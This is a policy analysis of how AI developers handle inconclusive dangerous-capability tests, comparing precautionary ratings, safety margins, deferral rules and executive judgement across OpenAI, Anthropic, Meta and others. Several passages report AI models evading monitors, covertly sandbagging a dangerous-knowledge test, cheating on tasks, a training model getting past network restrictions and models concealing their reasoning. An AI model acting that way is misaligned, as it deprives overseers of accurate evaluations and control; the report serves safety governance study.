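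These results match the Critical threshold quite closely, but deciding whether they meet it still takes some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's examples come from browsers, their JavaScript engines and an operating system. OpenAI nonetheless concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. The precaution was therefore justified, although we can't infer from one confirmed case how often such alarms are right.

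OpenAI attached conditions to the release. Distribution began on 3 September with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The lasting restriction was on use. OpenAI first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have to stop the rest, about one attempt in 12.

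### Safety margins

A safety margin applies the same precaution to a numerical limit. The developer acts once a result is close enough to the limit that the true value might have reached it.

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 6 out of 20. The measured rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model is over the limit. If the model solved 60 out of 200, the interval would run from about 24% to 37%, and the developer could rule it out as far as chance is concerned. More tasks won't correct for testers' poor prompts or weak tools, so the margin has to allow for those as well.

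The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for a margin of this kind. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, makes the margin depend on how uncertain the developer is. METR doesn't present the template as a recommendation, but one of its sample thresholds can illustrate how a margin works. A model crosses this threshold if it solves, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

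The same measurement can lead to different decisions, depending on how much the testers think they may have missed. Suppose they measure a model at three hours. If they think better tools could double that figure, their cautious estimate is six hours and the model stays under the threshold. If they think better tools could triple it, the estimate is nine hours and the developer applies the safeguards.

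OpenAI gives its precautionary ratings as an example of a safety margin but doesn't say how wide the margin is. Its biology tests for Astra are more specific. Because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly even if it knows the answers, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test given to GPT-6 Astra | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Level that suggests High |
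|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment puts Astra above the level on the tacit knowledge test, which raises its total from two tests out of four to three. OpenAI cited these three results when it gave Astra the precautionary High rating. It also said that two of the three tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models, so the results are weaker evidence for High than they first appear. That does not matter much on the precautionary view, because the results were not meant to prove that Astra was at High, and they plainly do not rule it out.

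### When the safeguards do not exist yet

Precaution was fairly easy for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex because the companies had prepared for it. It is much harder when a model reaches a level for which the developer has no safeguards ready. For example, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

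OpenAI did not fully halt Astra's development. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that some training and testing of Astra met its new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for its latest models, including some training of Astra, for two weeks, but described this as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which is milder than the clause's wording.

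OpenAI did not mention the clause in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. It could argue that the clause did not apply in August because Astra had not yet been rated Critical. But OpenAI was treating the model as possibly Critical for security purposes, and a developer that acts as if a danger were present would normally accept the halt too. By the time of the formal rating, OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient.

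OpenAI could also argue that it had met the condition almost at once, because the clause asks it to have "specified" the safeguards, and it announced a list of controls on the day it announced the doubt. On this possible reading, the halt would last only as long as it takes to write a list. Version 2 refers to a standard in an appendix for High, but OpenAI never added a matching standard for Critical to the published framework. The nearest equivalent is its post of 1 September, in which OpenAI said that the safeguards must stop malicious users from carrying out such attacks and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

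The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August did not arrive in time either. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version. The rewrite does not appear to have been published since, although OpenAI published a new account of its safety reviews on 18 November.

OpenAI could have stopped more of its work in August than it did. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The partial pause in August let it continue work that met the new controls, including some of the testing it needed to find out whether Astra was dangerous. The need for that testing is a reasonable argument for writing a different clause, but it does not show that OpenAI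 followed the clause it had.

### What precaution costs

OpenAI reported that even the partial pause came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Some of these drawbacks also weaken the claim that unnecessary safeguards do little harm. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful to the people who repair them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to close security holes. If attackers already have other capable tools, a restriction that slows defenders could leave some systems less safe. The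 imbalance between the two mistakes is therefore clearer for biological weapons, where few people need the dangerous details for their work, than for hacking. Giving vetted defenders access reduces the problem but does not help small organisations that can't get vetted.

The benefit of a safeguard also depends on what other developers do, since a blocked attacker may be able to use another company's model. Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that its own change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This exception is substantial because the same doubt about a model could lead to weaker protections after a competitor's careless release.

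This approach also cannot settle doubt about whether safeguards work. If a developer doesn't know whether a model can help make a weapon, it can add the safeguards meant for models that can. But if it doesn't know whether those safeguards work, treating the danger as present establishes only that they are needed. The developer must then find better ones, restrict access further or hold the model back. Doubt about a model's intentions is similar, because the main remedy is monitoring, which can fail. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to hide what it was doing.

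### Where precaution stops

In practice, developers who treat an unresolved danger as present do so one level at a time. If they always assumed the worst, they would have to give every model the highest rating, because no test can rule out an ability with certainty.

OpenAI, for example, rated Astra High in biology because it could not rule that level out, and then asked separately whether the model might be Critical. It gave Astra four tests of biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. On three of them, it also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. Astra fell short of the Critical level on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

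The reasoning is consistent with the precautionary view if the four tests are good enough to rule Critical out, but their limits are provisional. OpenAI said the limits were difficult to set for three of the tests and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth, which tests predictions of whether modified virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600. A 15% safety margin would have lowered that limit to 0.51, below Astra's score. The other three results were further from their limits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra was the first model in its tests to produce usable protein designs within the limits of one task. This finding makes a narrow margin harder to defend, although it isn't evidence of a Critical ability.

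Anthropic stopped at a similar point with Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card (September 2026), it treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. Anthropic had been running protections against help with known weapons since Opus 4, so assuming that a new model has reached CB-1 takes relatively little extra work. Assuming CB-2 would mean protecting against well-resourced expert teams, who are harder to stop with filters designed mainly for novices.

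The case for stopping short of the highest level depends on low scores reflecting what the model can do, and Astra's results give some reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, but caught nearly all of them when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, and there is no sign that it held back in the biology tests. But a developer that cannot detect sandbagging needs evidence that the model was trying, as well as low scores, to rule out a dangerous ability.

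## The view that an undecided case should wait for more evidence

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can postpone the decision and test further. The argument for waiting is that a few more weeks of testing may do far less harm than releasing a dangerous model or scrapping a safe one.

A developer that takes precautions can act while it is still in doubt, but the doubt may then never be resolved, as happened with Claude Opus 4. On the waiting view, the developer should gather the evidence needed to resolve it. A developer can do both, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra in August 2026 and kept testing it until September. The two views lead to different decisions when the safeguards would take longer to build than the tests would take to run, or would make a harmless model much less useful.

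### More testing as an official outcome

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) postpone its finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, on whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

| Question for the SAG | Evidence favours release | Evidence is not enough | Evidence counts against release |
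|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Not crossed, so no further action | "Deep dive" research | Crossed, so add safeguards and assess them |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Sufficient, so recommend deployment | Further evaluation of the safeguards | Insufficient, so improve them or change the conditions of release |

A deep dive checks the findings of the quick automated tests. It may involve experts who try to misuse the model, an outside evaluator or laboratory studies, and the SAG can ask for other work. OpenAI mentions a finding of "not crossed" only for models whose automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds. A model that scores above a threshold therefore seems to need safeguards or a deep dive, although the framework presents its three outcomes only as examples of what the SAG can do.

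Neither row of the table contains a permanent refusal. An unfavourable finding normally holds up the planned release while staff build safeguards, and an undecided finding normally holds it up while they take more measurements.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no time limit for a deep dive and doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to say beforehand what result would end it. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, so the wait may end before the evidence is available.

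Meta has similar options but makes a single decision. Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for "further testing or information", or requires stronger safeguards or other changes. Doubt about what the model can do or whether the safeguards work can lead to the same request for more testing.

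### When a delay is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *A* the cost of approving an unsafe model, and *R* the cost of rejecting a safe one. A delay costs *c*, and the developer knows the answer when it ends. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- *qA* for approving the model now
- (1 − *q*)*R* for rejecting it now
- *c* for waiting

Approving has a lower expected loss than waiting if *q* is below *c*/*A*, and rejecting does if *q* is above 1 − *c*/*R*. The developer should wait if *q* is between these two cutoffs.

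Suppose that approving an unsafe model is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, with *A* = 100 and *R* = 10. If delay causes a loss of 1, the developer should approve a model when its chance of being unsafe is below 1%, reject it when the chance is above 90%, and wait in between. At 2%, the developer should wait because approval has an expected loss of 2, which exceeds the loss from delay. At 80%, more testing is still worthwhile because the model has a 20% chance of being safe, so rejection also has an expected loss of 2.

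If the delay costs 5, the band shrinks to between 5% and 50%. It vanishes once *c* reaches *AR*/(*A* + *R*), which is about 9.1 here. The developer should then decide at once, with a single cutoff at *q* = *R*/(*A* + *R*), or 9.1%. (The two figures match only because *A* is 100.)

A developer can use this result to choose cutoffs for the number of criteria a model passes. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, unsafe models pass each of 12 independent criteria half the time, and safe models pass each one 80% of the time. The number of passes then determines the probability that a model is unsafe.

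| Criteria passed out of 12 | Probability that the model is unsafe | Decision if *c* = 1 | Decision if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | 87% | Wait | Reject |
| 6 | 62% | Wait | Reject |
| 7 | 29% | Wait | Wait |
| 8 | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| 9 | 2.5% | Wait | Approve |
| 10 | 0.6% | Approve | Approve |

With the smaller delay penalty, the approve cutoff is 10 passes and the reject cutoff is 4. With the larger penalty, they are 9 and 6. The decision on a model with 7 passes should wait in both cases. In practice, a developer would have only rough guesses for the pass rates and the share of unsafe models, and the number of passes would be less informative if tests tended to fail together.

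*c* is also hard to estimate, but Anthropic has given some indication of how developers value time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported in late 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

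Suppose a developer would lose a three-month lead if a safe model were rejected, and the loss is proportional to the length of the delay. A six-week delay would then cause nearly half the loss of a rejection, which is close to the case where *c* is 5 and *R* is 10. On that estimate, six weeks of testing would be worthwhile for far fewer models than those in the band from 1% to 90%.

The cutoffs also depend on whose costs the developer counts. The public would bear most of *A*, whereas the developer bears most of *c*. With *c* = 1, a developer that counted only a fifth of the harm would use *A* = 20 and approve models with up to a 5% chance of being unsafe.

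### If the delay does not settle the matter

All of this assumes that the developer knows the answer when the delay ends. If the tests give an answer only with probability *s*, and otherwise give no information, the band narrows as if the loss from the delay had risen from *c* to *c*/*s*. With *c* = 1 and an even chance of an answer, the developer should wait between 2% and 80%. With a one-in-five chance, the band runs from 5% to 50%, and it disappears when the chance falls to about 11%.

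The developer could try again after a failed round. If every round had the same chance of success, *s*, the developer would need 1/*s* rounds on average and the band would be the same. But a method that has failed once is usually less likely to work the next time, so the case for waiting tends to weaken with each failed round.

Tests can also be wrong. Suppose a test misses 30% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the developer follows its result. With *c* = 1, waiting is then worthwhile only if the probability that the model is unsafe is between about 2% and 22%. Most of the band disappears because a clean result can't justify approving a model that was already strongly suspected of being unsafe. If the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the test, a clean result would reduce that only to 24%, and the developer should still reject it.

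### Where the idea comes from

Factory inspectors used a rule of this kind long before anyone applied one to AI. In 1941, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published tables for *double sampling*. An inspector might draw 50 parts from a batch, accept the batch if at most 1 is defective, and reject it if 4 or more are. With 2 or 3 defects, the inspector draws another 50 parts, accepts the batch if the total is at most 4, and rejects it otherwise, so no batch remains undecided after the second draw.

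During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a *sequential test*, in which the tester compares how well two hypotheses explain the results after every observation and decides whether to stop. Suppose a safe model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts to obtain it, and an unsafe model does so in 20%. If the developer accepts about a 5% risk of rejecting a safe model and the same risk of approving an unsafe one, it stops testing once the results are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

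Three harmful answers in a row would be enough to reject the model, and 18 harmless ones in a row to approve it. For each harmful answer, the developer needs about eight more harmless ones for approval. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, if one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

C. K. Chow applied similar reasoning to machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's *reject option*, the machine leaves a character unnamed if its best guess is too uncertain, and a person can read it instead. "Reject" here means leaving the case undecided, not refusing approval. Chow's rule is the formula above when both mistakes are equally bad.

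The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed a general theory of *three-way decisions*, in which one accepts, rejects or defers. Yao gives each action a cost that depends on what is actually true. This is useful for AI releases because delaying a safe model loses sales and deprives people of a useful tool, whereas delaying an unsafe one costs little more than the tests. If the cost of delay is 1 for a safe model and 0.2 for an unsafe one, with *A* and *R* as before, the developer should reject the model only when the probability that it is unsafe is above about 98%. That may help explain why neither OpenAI nor Meta lists a final rejection among its outcomes.

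### Deciding by confidence interval

A developer may know how uncertain its measurements are even if it cannot put a probability on the danger. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses this uncertainty to test software that advises doctors. The procedure sets a numerical limit for each criterion and estimates a 95% confidence interval by recalculating the result on many random resamples of the test data. The software passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if it all lies on the other side. If the interval contains the limit, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the developer needs a larger test set.

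One criterion limits how much the software's ability to separate patients with a condition from those without it may differ between groups of patients. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the gap between the best and worst groups may be no more than 0.05. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a gap of 0.262 in 99,492 records from US hospitals, which clearly fails the criterion. On data from 4,096 people in a national health survey, the procedure gave inconclusive results. The software is ready only if it passes every criterion that counts towards deployment, so one inconclusive result is enough to hold it back.

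A developer cannot work out where to set a limit by collecting more data. Another criterion limits how many patients get a different decision when staff record the same medical facts differently. In one check, the software failed with the limit at 5% of patients and passed at 7.5%. The interval was narrow enough to fit between the two limits, so the verdict depended entirely on which one was used. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their limits as starting values that users should adjust.

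The interval rule also gives equal weight to wrong approvals and wrong rejections. A developer that considers a wrong approval ten times as bad as a wrong rejection could require more confidence to approve a release than to reject it, which would widen the undecided band on the approval side.

How long a model stays undecided depends on how close its score is to the limit. Suppose the limit is solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 45%, the developer needs about 380 tasks to show it is below the limit. If the model solves 48%, the developer needs about 2,400, and at 49%, about 9,600. Tasks that resemble real attacks take a lot of expert work to build, so a developer may run out of them before it can clear a model near the limit.

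Adding tasks until the interval looks favourable also raises the chance of clearing a model wrongly. A single 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the limit. That chance rises to about 7% if the developer checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first clear result. Wald's test avoids this increase because its stopping points already allow for repeated checks.

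### When more tests leave the question open

Statistical error is only one reason for doubt, and often not the main one. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

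Suppose a developer had set a limit of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the limit on the lowest estimate and above it on the other two. Testing the model on more tasks would make each estimate more precise, but the developer would still have to choose which one to use.

Whether to count a run as a success when the model used an unintended trick depends on the danger being tested. An attacker doesn't care whether a break-in works the way the test designer intended, so counting every trick as a failure could understate the risk of hacking. A model that cheats on a research task may only have exploited the scoring, and counting that run as a success would then overstate its skill at research. A developer could settle part of the question by reading the records of the runs, or by closing the loopholes and testing again. Either would probably help more than repeating the same test.

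Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic raised a similar concern about safety tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026. The paper argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but help after the user has gradually changed the context. The developer would need tests with long conversations to study that weakness, since thousands more single prompts would give little information about it.

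Learning from observation is even harder if a model hides what it is doing. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If the sources are right, a developer could become more confident after a long period of apparently good behaviour without having learned much about the model.

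Meta has a rule for some dangers that it can't measure. A model reaches Meta's critical risk level if it would uniquely enable a route to catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. This includes new dangers whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot "adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Meta will then continue development only if it has completed its risk assessments and its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta therefore takes a precautionary approach to such a model, and more testing alone is not enough for development to continue.

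Waiting worked for Astra. Within 25 days, OpenAI had established that the model had the dangerous ability. A working attack on a hardened system is direct evidence of the ability, but no single failure could have shown that Astra lacked it, because the testers might have succeeded with better tools or another week. Further tests are therefore most likely to settle a case quickly if the model is dangerous and the ability is safe to demonstrate. Hacking is safer to demonstrate than the ability to make biological weapons, because testers can attack an isolated computer but cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

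The strongest version of the waiting view would require the developer to name the test it is waiting for, the results that would lead to approval or rejection, a deadline, and the decision it will make by default if the test is inconclusive by then. Double sampling has all of these, since the inspector knows before drawing the first sample how the second will decide the case. OpenAI's framework specifies none of them for a deep dive. Without a deadline, waiting may amount to rejection for customers, even while the company's own staff keep using the model.

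### What happens to the model in the meantime

While a model waits for a verdict, its developer has to decide who may use it. OpenAI explained in its account of 18 November 2026 that a model goes through one safety review before employees get it and another before outside users do. A model can therefore pass the first review and be undecided at the second, so employees may already be using it while the company is unsure whether to release it to the public.

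The most cautious choice is to stop running the model. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 covered evaluation as well as training. Such a pause prevents harm while engineers repair the controls, but it produces no new evidence about what the models can do, so a developer waiting for test results has to let someone run the model.

Employees can learn a lot about an undecided model by using it internally for real work, but this also raises the risk. According to IT之家's summary of OpenAI's account, employees can give a model in internal use access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some unreleased models are said to be far more capable than the public ones. Employees may therefore be working with a more dangerous system than any customer can use.

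Harm from using the model internally during the delay narrows the range of *q* over which the developer should wait. With *A* = 100, *R* = 10 and *c* = 1, if using an unsafe model internally would do a tenth of the harm of releasing it, the expected loss from waiting rises by 10*q*. The developer should then reject the model once *q* exceeds 45%, rather than 90%, while the lower cutoff hardly changes.

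The new cutoff assumes that a rejected model goes out of use. If the company rejects a public release but lets its staff keep using the model, the internal risk remains. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues more broadly that the risks from these models depend on how developers use and govern them internally.

A developer can also gather evidence by giving an undecided model to a small group of outside users. Meta allows "controlled deployments", in which a limited percentage of a product's users get a model before its wider release. If the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous fields than those in earlier trials or releases, Meta first makes a preliminary assessment. If the assessment finds materially higher risk, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before the trial. The full report comes with the wider release and includes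 what Meta learned from the trial.

A small trial can reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. A group of vetted testers would be even less likely to include one, although testers can deliberately imitate an attacker. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a release to millions of people would be safe.

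A small release is also easier to reverse than a large one, but only if the developer keeps control of the model. Meta's policy covers open releases as well, in which anyone can download the model's weights. The company can't take back downloaded copies if later tests go badly, so a developer planning an open release has more reason to finish its tests first.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes asking for evidence earlier, while a model is still in training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is building towards this. According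 to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that the extra evidence will slow down its releases.

Under such a rule, a developer could hold a doubtful model before it became more capable and before most employees had access to it. But an unfinished model gives weaker evidence about the finished one. The developer might settle every question at one stage of training and face the same questions again after the next.

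## The view that accountable people inside the company should judge

When testing is inconclusive, the developer must decide on incomplete evidence. On this view, the decision belongs to named people who know the model, can weigh every kind of evidence about it and are accountable for the result. They may use a count of passed criteria as evidence, but it does not bind them.

### What a person can weigh that a count cannot

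Tests of dangerous ability are *proxies* that measure something easier to observe than the danger itself. Some are much better proxies than others, but a simple count gives them all equal weight.

Suppose a developer runs six strong tests and six weak ones. Dangerous models fail each strong test 70% of the time and safe models 5% of the time. For each weak test, the rates are 50% and 40%. One model in ten is dangerous, and the test results are independent. A model whose only failures are three weak tests has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being dangerous, compared with 76% for a model whose only failures are three strong tests. Both models pass 9 of the 12 tests, so the rule with cutoffs at 9 and 4 would approve both.

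A weighted formula would also tell these models apart if the developer knew the percentages. The argument for judgement is that the developer usually doesn't know them, because the same test can be informative for one model and useless for another. The other model may have seen the answers in training, refuse the questions or notice that it is being tested. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" partly so that reviewers can consider how sound the test methods were.

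In October 2024, Anthropic replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

Research on prediction gives some reason to doubt that experts do better than rules. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mainly from medicine and psychology, that compared expert judgement with formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, thought people should overrule a formula in some cases, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema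 this week but they know he has just broken his leg.

Finding that a model has seen the test answers can justify an exception to the decision rule. But experts tend to see too many exceptions, and they learn to see fewer mainly by finding out when they were wrong. They rarely find this out from release decisions, because if no catastrophe follows a release, they may have been right about the danger or just lucky.

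Signing for a decision should also make people more careful, since they cannot blame a formula if the model does harm. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies set few consequences for signing off on a bad decision. Both companies promise corrective action when someone breaks the rules, and an executive who follows the procedure but judges badly has not broken any.

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

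OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates ("OpenAI Leadership"), then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms, so a member who often recommended against release could lose the seat within a year, although nothing public suggests that this has happened. When members disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends, and the chief executive can overrule the group.

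OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require leadership to tell the board before a release that it has overruled the SAG, so the board might reverse a decision only after customers had the model.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee the most serious risks in the European Union. OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for details on who decides, and does not explain what would happen if the Irish directors objected to a release that leadership had approved.

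In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the SAG reviews every release that the framework covers. The looser wording may only reflect the account's wider scope, which includes training and internal use. If it applies to public releases too, OpenAI could release some models without consulting the SAG.

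The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, a modest check that makes it harder for leadership to overrule the group unnoticed.

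### Anthropic: two people approve

At Anthropic, specialists draft a *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers from the company's models and of its precautions, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says its members hold no equity and are independent of management and investors.

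Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, so many releases fall between two reports. For those releases, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed.

The policy in force since July 2026 calls for both the chief executive and the officer to approve a Risk Report but has no rule for settling a disagreement between them. Read literally, the policy lets either of them block a report by refusing. In practice the chief executive would probably prevail, because the officer is a member of staff.

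The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the requirement as applying to decisions based "partly" on such an argument, which would cover more cases than the current wording. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument's role was major.

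In all other cases, the policy gives the board and the Trust no veto over a release. They could still act indirectly, since a board can normally replace a chief executive and the Trust elects some of the directors. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum post, quotes an announcement in which Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. A commenter on the post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Replacing directors is also too slow to settle a dispute about one model.

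### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The policies of these four companies also leave the decision to people inside the company. The entries for Google, Microsoft and Amazon come from their February 2025 policies, so the names of the bodies may have changed.

| Company | Who receives the evidence or reviews the plan | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | The "appropriate" governance body |
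| Meta | The officers who make the decision | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, who also get a recommendation | The same executives, or their delegates |
| Amazon | The head of the model team, the Chief Security Officer and lawyers | Senior leadership |

Google listed three councils that might review its response to a model near a critical level. It joined them with "and/or" and did not rank them, so an outsider can't tell whether one council could stop a release that another supported. At Meta, approval by either officer appears to be enough, so a disagreement between them would not by itself hold back a model. Amazon includes the head of the team that built the model among those who receive the evidence. That person knows the model well but has an obvious interest in releasing it.

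### How Anthropic judged its AI research threshold

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on judgement once the tests are no longer informative. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

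In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. In the final tally, none said it could. They estimated that the model raised their own output by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

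At first, five of the 16 had indicated that the model could already do the job or probably could with better scaffolding. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task, so Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

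This is close to a count of votes, but Anthropic published no cutoff for it in advance. Suppose Anthropic had decided that two or fewer yes answers would rule the threshold out and nine or more would mean the model had crossed it. The first answers would have left the model in the undecided band and the final answers would have cleared the model, so the verdict would have depended entirely on the follow-up conversations.

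Those conversations may well have corrected misunderstandings, but following up with just the people who said yes can only reduce the number of yes answers. A fairer check would also have followed up with some of the people who said no, in case they had thought the threshold was harder to meet than it was.

The survey was also small. If the 16 respondents were a random sample of technical staff, a result of zero would still be compatible with up to 17% of their colleagues believing that the model could do the job. The respondents worked for the same company and probably used the model in similar ways, so they may have made the same errors.

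When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that clearly exceeded that one. It therefore published a report for Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to do if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so a wrong answer from the staff survey would have mattered less.

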